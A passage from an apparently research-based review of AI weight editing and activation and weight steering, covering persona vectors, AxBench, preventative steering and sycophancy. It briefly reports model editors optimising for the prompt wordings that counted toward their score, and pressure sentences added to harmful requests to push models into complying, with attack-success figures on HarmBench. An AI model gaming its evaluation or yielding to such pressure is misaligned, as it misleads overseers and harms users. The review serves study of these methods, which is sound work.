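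The editors had optimised for the wording they knew would count towards their score. When GPT-6 Astra knew that four wordings would count, its average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. Its accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the median edit grew from about 546,000 weights to 8.7 million. Skianis and Likas then tested five more wordings, chosen before they saw any results. The edits scored 20.9% on these, models fine-tuned on only the original wording scored between 17.1% and 29.8%, and the model with examples in its prompt scored 79.9%. Neither editing nor fine-tuning generalises well from examples in one format, so putting examples in the prompt works better for a user who can't control the wording.

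The shared format also causes problems when one model has to do two tasks. Gemini 4 Argon edited the model to give opposites, then was asked to make it give capitals without being told about the first edit. It copied the embeddings of "Country" and "Capital" into the format tokens. The neurons for opposites were intact, but accuracy on opposites fell from 90.5% to 0% because the model now treated every query as a country. Fine-tuning on one task after another also erased earlier tasks, though not always the same ones.

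Gemini did much better when it had information about the first edit. It could then find the old edit by comparing the weights with the original model's, and it rewrote the old keys so that they stayed inactive on the new task's inputs. Over three pairs of tasks it averaged 91.7%, compared with about 84% for fine-tuning on the examples of both tasks. Both averages use one run per pair. The result still illustrates what a readable edit allows, since nobody could repair an ordinary fine-tune this way.

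### Larger edits do more damage

Across all the models that they edited, Skianis and Likas counted how often an edit raised perplexity by more than 5%:

| Weights changed | Edits that raised perplexity by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 | 0 of 44 |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 4 of 41 |
| More than 10 million | 5 of 14 |

This is a correlation across different tasks, models and editors, and hard tasks may have led the editors to make both larger and riskier changes. The number of weights changed also doesn't show how far each one moved. One edit changed 118 million weights in Mistral-7B without affecting perplexity, while in a two-task experiment a single last-layer gate weight with a value of about 2,600 raised perplexity above 10¹². Small edits can also cause harm that doesn't show up in perplexity. Gemini's edits to the 0.5B model lowered scores on the other tasks by 13 points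 on average, and two of those edits had changed only 4,478 weights.

The edits generally got larger as the models grew and the tasks got harder. On three of the simple tasks, Fable 5.1 still needed to change at most 0.001% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to come within six points of the prompted model. On harder tasks, such as counting a word's letters, converting Roman numerals and writing Pig Latin, Gemini 4 Argon changed between 29,000 and 7.06 billion of the 7B model's weights. The upper figure is most of the network.

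On the six 7B tasks that it finished, Gemini averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for the rank-one update. Almost all of its lead over LoRA comes from three spelling tasks. On the other three, Gemini averaged 95.8% and LoRA 94.2%. To count letters, Gemini computed the length of every token in the vocabulary, wrote the table into the embeddings and used an attention head to add up the lengths. Gemini could program the rule directly this way, whereas LoRA had to learn it from 16 words.

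Results on the 14B model show the risks of such large changes. The letter-counting edit scored 16%, compared with 98% for the prompted model. An unfinished edit for naming a word's last letter scored 99% but raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

### Whether the editors understand the weights

Takehi and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra as reasoning about what each part of a network computes. Part of their evidence is that, given only the raw numbers, it could name the game a small network plays. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Qwen edit used a different technique, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model. Its success at naming the game therefore can't explain why the Qwen edit worked.

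Models can identify a game from weights, but this ability is narrow. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They named the right game in all 12 trials, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Most of the information came from the input layer, which records where objects appear on the board. On three new games, GPT-6 Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the game worked.

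Goworek and colleagues also examined the networks that GPT-6 Astra writes from scratch. Its network for the game Breakout was a program translated into weights. Two language models turned it back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Writing networks from scratch worked poorly for tasks that no simple program can do. GPT-6 Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits scored 50%, compared with 82% for matching each image to an average digit and 97% for ordinary training.

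A model can also seem to understand weights when it is relying on prior knowledge. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of vehicles and animals, Claude correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the groups, but all its interpretations of class pairs were wrong, which suggests it relied on the order it remembered. Ahmed tested only one model, and only on reading weights, so the result doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra arrives at its edits.

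If understanding isn't essential, a much weaker editor should sometimes succeed. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model received a list of its weight matrices and some statistics, then proposed a change, which a fixed program kept if the edited model solved more practice problems. The best results were increases from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edit raised the MATH-500 score to 24.2% by changing only 16 numbers, which control how fast information about earlier text fades in the first layer.

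There was little evidence that the small model understood why its edits worked. When the matrices were listed in layer order, 62% of its valid edits targeted the first layer listed. It often copied numbers it had just read, and its entire explanation for one accepted edit was a sentence about the price of a chair. The best results were selected from 12 or 24 searches, while ordinary runs, chosen in advance, gained 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

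Ling and colleagues then tried 352 random edits per benchmark on the original model. Most had no effect or did harm, but the best scored 22.3% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MATH-500. GPT-6 Astra had also published a simpler edit, which zeroes part of an attention matrix, and it scored about the same as the best random edits. GPT-6 Astra's main edit, which changes the value vectors, scored 66.9% and 49.5% in the same evaluation. Random edits can therefore break some of the loops, but the much larger gain comes from using the measured loop direction.

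That direction doesn't have to come from a frontier model. *Edits Without Abilities* notes that other frontier models reproduced the loop fix, and Barry came close with a repetition detector and a linear program. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) replaced the editor with fixed formulas that turn measurements from the running model into weight changes. On matched tasks from a public benchmark, the formulas scored 81.07 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75.73, although the formulas trailed on one group of tasks. The formulas also helped when a language model used them as a tool. Kimi-K3.1 scored 10.33 when it wrote its own scripts, 29.88 with standard tools and 65.66 with Yao's formulas.

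Much of the work thus looks like diagnosis followed by ordinary linear algebra. The language model contributes most when somebody has to recognise the fault, choose a strategy or notice that a strategy has failed. Its account of an edit also needs checking. Skianis and Likas found five edits by Gemini 4 Argon that contained an easily readable neuron, but other weight changes produced the effect.

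### Deleting weights on the key side

Ordinary training can also find a small change to the weights, without a special editing method. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (2026) introduces Bit-Mask Tuning, which learns whether to keep each weight in the gate projection (the matrix of the neurons' gate vectors) or set it to zero. The method changes no other weights, so the value vectors stay unchanged.

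Setting one entry of a gate vector to zero changes when a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron has the gate vector (1, −1) and its input match is 1. In the state (2, 1), the gate match is 2 − 1 = 1 and the coefficient is Swish(1), or 0.73. Setting the −1 to zero raises the gate match to 2 and the coefficient to 1.76, so the neuron writes more than twice as much of the same value vector. In the state (0, 1), the same edit raises the gate match from −1 to 0, so the neuron writes nothing, where before it subtracted 0.27 times its value vector.

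In the largest models tested, zeroing fewer than 0.05% of the weights (under four million in a model with eight billion) matched full fine-tuning. This held for training on worked answers, for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and for a form of distillation in which the model learns from its own outputs. With reinforcement learning, the gap to full fine-tuning narrowed steadily as the models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion weights, so zeroing weights may not be enough for small models.

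The masked models also kept their accuracy on earlier tasks throughout training, while full fine-tuning gradually changed it. A mask takes up several thousand times less storage than a full copy of the weights, but finding which weights to delete still takes a training run with the same kind of data as fine-tuning. The editors in Skianis and Likas's experiment needed only sixteen examples and a few dozen runs of the model.

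## Steering activations and adding weight differences

Activation steering also needs little data. It adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves the weights unchanged. Weight steering applies the same idea to the weights, adding the difference between the weights of two fine-tuned models.

### Making a vector from contrasting prompts

A typical steering vector is the difference between two averages. Researchers run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that show its opposite, record the residual stream at one layer, and compute

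v = (average state with the trait) − (average state without it)

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this for character traits such as sycophancy. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, first under a prompt that asks for the trait and then under one that asks for its opposite. A second model judges the answers and discards those that do not fit. The researchers then run both sets through the model to be steered and average its states over all the answer tokens.

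Suppose the average state is (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 2) on frank ones. The vector is then the difference, (2, −1). Subtracting it once moves the average flattering state onto the average frank one, and subtracting half of it moves it halfway there.

The vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, a common sycophancy vector comes from comparing answers that agree with the user's opinion with answers that disagree, so it may also pick up other differences between the answers. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the answer fixed and comparing the same question with and without the user's opinion.

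### Where to add it and how strongly

Steering replaces the state x at the chosen layer and tokens with x + αv, where a negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers usually find the layer and the strength α by trial. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. Stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method. In the earlier layers, raising the strength past some point also made the concept begin to fade from the answers.

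A steering strength that suits one model may not suit another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) scales its vectors to length 1 but uses a strength of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. It also tests ten random vectors at the same strength, because adding a large enough vector in any direction can change a model's answers.

### Differences from a value vector edit

A steering vector can change from one request to the next, but unlike a value vector edit, it is not gated by a neuron. Adila and colleagues point out that steering after a layer adjusts the sum of the incoming stream and the layer's contribution, whereas fine-tuning the layer adjusts only the contribution. Each method can therefore make changes that the other cannot, and in their experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone.

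Researchers can also write a steering direction into the weights, but the behaviour may not last. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that the old behaviour could largely return after further training, although that training reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average and never more than 2%. The training changed the edited direction more than random ones, but about 93% of that change did not go toward reversing the edit. Finding the edit intact in the weights therefore does not show that it still works.

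### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* compares steering with the obvious alternatives on 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

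score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any zero rating makes the score zero. This scoring penalises steering that produces answers that constantly mention the bridge but don't address the question.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to internal states) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
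| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts) | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Steering with a difference of averages scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The larger model was much better at following prompts but no easier to steer. Probes matched differences of averages at detecting concepts in text but were among the worst directions for steering, so a direction that separates two kinds of text does not necessarily produce either kind. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained to detect and steer at the same time, came closest to fine-tuning.

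Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrates autoencoder features. They used people's tags on Stack Exchange posts to match features to topics, and chose a separate strength for each feature. Features selected this way came close to the LoRA score but not to the prompting score. They kept only the best matches, so the result applies to topics the autoencoder has a good feature for.

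*AxBench* also calls the prompt baseline somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. For a user who only wants the result, that training is a reason to use a prompt. But *AxBench* mostly tests whether a method can add a topic, which is easy to ask for in words. Prompts can do much worse at removing a habit, as Hassani and colleagues found with sycophancy.

### Reliability across models

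Many steering methods look dependable because their inventors tested them on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten solved examples, and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole state at one layer, copied from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without any. The researchers compared each steered model with the same model given five examples, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

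| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best settings found for each model and task. The best layer varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. For naming capitals, one Mistral model needed 128 heads before the function vector had any effect, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all its heads. This conflicts with the idea behind function vectors that a few heads carry a task.

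The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an early layer and the last. It raised the first Llama model's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32%, but left most other models' accuracy unchanged and lowered Qwen2-72B's from 44% to 39%. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer provided little information.

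The study does not give a failure rate for persona vectors, because none of its three methods is the plain difference of averages. Other work suggests that persona vectors also have limits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors and finds that overall structure and style are the easiest to steer, while unusual styles and those that appear only in parts of the text are the hardest. Combining up to four vectors weakened both the traits and the coherence of the text with every combination method tested.

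Reasoning models may need their own steering vectors. For *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built a set of 470 items on cognitive biases such as framing. A direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason step by step.

### Sycophancy in the prompt and in the response

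Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked whether it matters where code applies a sycophancy direction. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic or not, which created a measurable gap in behaviour. They then tried to close the gap by steering, on 300 new questions:

| Intervention | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
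| Prompt direction, layer 15, all prompt tokens | 54.5% |
| Response direction, layer 20, after the first answer token | 21.0% |
| Both | 74.9% |

The effects of the two interventions are almost additive, so each seems to change something that the other doesn't. The experiment can't show that timing is the reason, because the interventions also used different directions and layers. The sycophancy also came from an instruction, and sycophancy learned in training may respond differently.

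The researchers also tested how much of the behaviour the response direction accounts for. They replaced parts of the model's state in the sycophantic run with the matching parts from the other run and measured how far its preference for sycophantic answers fell. Replacing only the component along the response direction removed 29.7% of the difference between the runs. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The direction is useful for controlling sycophancy, but most of the natural difference between the runs lies outside it.

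The vector may not need to come from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* takes ready-made vectors from a model playing various roles, subtracts the model's default state, and finds that the resulting vectors work about as well as those made specifically for sycophancy.

### Subtracting only what is present

Hassani and colleagues gave steering a gate. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, whose separate MLPs are called experts. By swapping internal states between prompts with and without a user's opinion, they located the attention and expert components that carry the opinion's influence. They then compared two ways of removing a direction d from a component's output o. With d̂ as d scaled to length 1, these are

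constant: o becomes o − c‖d‖d̂

conditional: o becomes o − c(o · d̂)d̂

If d̂ = (1, 0), ‖d‖ = 2 and c = 1, both formulas change an output of (2, 1) to (0, 1). An output of (0, 1) contains none of the opinion, so the conditional formula leaves it unchanged, but the constant formula changes it to (−2, 1).

Applying the conditional formula to an MLP's output at every token would have the same effect as editing each value vector v to v − c(v · d̂)d̂, the formula that GPT-6 Astra used against loops. But Hassani and colleagues apply the conditional formula only at the token where the model chooses its answer, which a stored edit can't do.

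They also trained a small gate for each component that sets how much of the direction to subtract based on the component's current state. They measured the opinion's influence with multiple-choice questions. If the option that agrees with the user leads by 1.5 logits when the prompt contains the opinion and by 0.5 without it, the influence is 1. The table gives results for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite, in that order. The last three columns show accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

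| Method | Influence removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42 / 31 / 38% | 72 / 65 / 75 | 92 / 93 / 99 | 101 / 98 / 93 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77 / 87 / 60% | 100 / 92 / 103 | 86 / 85 / 80 | 102 / 86 / 66 |
| Learned gate | 90 / 63 / 32% | 115 / 111 / 115 | 82 / 85 / 89 | 98 / 96 / 96 |

Telling the models to be objective increased the influence by 8% to 29%. Conditional subtraction removed far more of it than constant subtraction and preserved mathematics performance. However, it lowered MMLU scores more than constant subtraction did in all three models, and it reduced Granite's TruthfulQA score by a third. Hassani and colleagues do not interpret the gate's scores above 100 as better reasoning. Every edit acted on a single token of a multiple-choice answer, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when a model writes freely.

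### Adding a difference between weights

Task arithmetic moves the subtraction from states to weights. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones gives a list of changes that one can scale and add to a related model. Lei and colleagues' number theory edit was of this kind. (Researchers often call such a difference a task vector, although it has nothing to do with the task vectors in *Steering off Course*, which are internal states.)

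Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses two fine-tuned models:

1. The original model answers simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a behaviour, and again under one that asks for the opposite.
2. LoRA trains one copy of the model on the first set of answers and another copy on the second, without the system prompts. This gives the weights θ₊ and θ₋.
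3. The difference θ₊ − θ₋, multiplied by a strength k, goes into the original weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

Subtracting one weight change from the other removes what the two training runs have in common. Suppose the first run changes two weights by (3, 1) and the second changes them by (3, −1), where the 3 comes from learning the format of the answers. The difference is (0, 2), which contains only the change due to the behaviour. As with a steering vector, one can adjust k without training again, and a negative k pushes towards the opposite behaviour. The change covers every matrix that LoRA trained, so it is much harder to inspect than an edited value vector.

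Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, using persona vectors made from the same kind of data. On sycophancy questions unlike the training examples, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. When used to steer models towards unethical choices, persona vectors also generalized less well to multiple-choice questions and more often made a model's written reasoning inconsistent with its final answer.

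Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than activation steering in another test. The researchers trained a model to answer every mathematics question, then wanted it to refuse harmful requests worded like mathematics problems. They had only a narrow set of openly harmful questions for this. Mixing refusals of those questions into the training data generalised surprisingly far, and weight steering also worked, but activation steering based on the same refusals did not.

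The evidence on side effects is thinner, because Fierro and Roger measured them only with narrow multiple-choice tests. A reader's rough, informal experiment tried to lower the weight a model gives to authority in moral questions without changing the weight it gives to care. Weight steering lowered authority by 0.89 logits and care by 0.49. A difference-of-averages steering vector lowered them by 1.93 and 1.72, and a prompt by 2.98 and 1.64. The side effect was therefore 55% of the intended effect for both weight steering and the prompt, and 89% for the steering vector. But weight steering ran at a weaker setting and the results varied a lot, so the prompt looks at least as good as weight steering.

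### Steering during training

Steering can also limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns from its training data. In preventative steering, developers add the trait's vector to the activations while the model trains on data that shows the trait, then remove the vector after training. The weights change less because the vector already supplies part of the trait. For example, if fitting the data requires a value of 5 along the trait direction and the model starts at 1, training has to add 4. With a steering vector that adds 3, training has to add only 1, so the model is at 2 instead of 5 after the vector is removed.

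This explanation gets the direction right but is too simple. Grant and colleagues measured which way training on answers full of malicious advice pushed the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without the steering vector, training pushed them further along the "evil" direction, and with it, the push reversed. When they cancelled this part of the training signal, the vector's protection weakened but did not disappear, so something else contributes too.

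On the most extreme data, ordinary training raised the model's evil score to 91.7 out of 100, while training with preventative steering raised it only to 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped. Preventative steering also interfered with harmless learning. When every malicious answer in the training data was in capital letters, the normally trained model wrote 99.4% in capitals, compared with 50.8% after preventative steering. Stronger steering almost completely prevented the evil trait, but it also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

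New facts show a similar trade-off. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more willing to invent things. They then reduced its hallucinations to the original level in two ways:

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | About 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
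| Steering during training | 79% |
| Steering the trained model as it runs | 37% |

Steering during training also preserved MMLU scores, while steering the finished model lowered them.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method related to this one, puts a request for the bad trait into the training prompts and leaves it out later. In Samyani's *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (2026), a small Gemma model learned less sycophancy from mathematics data with preventative steering than with inoculation, without getting worse at mathematics. This result depended on the prompts used to make the vector. A commenter noted that a vector made from prompts unrelated to the mathematics task did worse than inoculation. Grant and colleagues found a clearer difference in models that already had the evil trait, where steering removed much of it and inoculation removed little.

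### Less sycophancy without stronger refusal

Preventative steering can have side effects even when a model's MMLU score is stable. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models and tested their responses to harmful requests. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks in one benchmark, HarmBench, from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination trait itself fell much less. Part of the drop in attack success may be repair, because training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' safeguards.

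Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and they differed between safety benchmarks. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but testing on only one benchmark would have been misleading.

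Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested directly whether a model that is less eager to please also refuses harmful requests more often, as might be expected. In each of three Qwen3.5 models, they identified the sparse autoencoder feature that best separated sycophantic from independent answers. They added that feature's direction while training the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, then removed the direction before testing.

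In the largest model, with 35 billion weights, the share of sycophantic answers was about 33%, compared with 86% after ordinary fine-tuning, a relative reduction of 62.0%. Refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 percentage points. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Random autoencoder directions could match or exceed the gains in refusal, so even the small improvement can't be attributed to reduced sycophancy.

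The result was different when the user applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request that praised the model, for example, or expressed disappointment, and urged it to comply. Training on sycophantic answers had made the models much worse at refusing these requests. Steering during training won back some or all of the loss:

| Model | Refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning (points) | Refusals regained with steering (points) |
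|---|---|---|
| 2B | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| 9B | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| 35B | 27.7 | 26.4 |

The researchers chose these versions after trying several strengths, and they changed some training settings during the work, so the gains may be smaller in a new test. In the two larger models, steering only limited the damage that the sycophantic training data caused, and neither model refused more often under pressure than it had before training.
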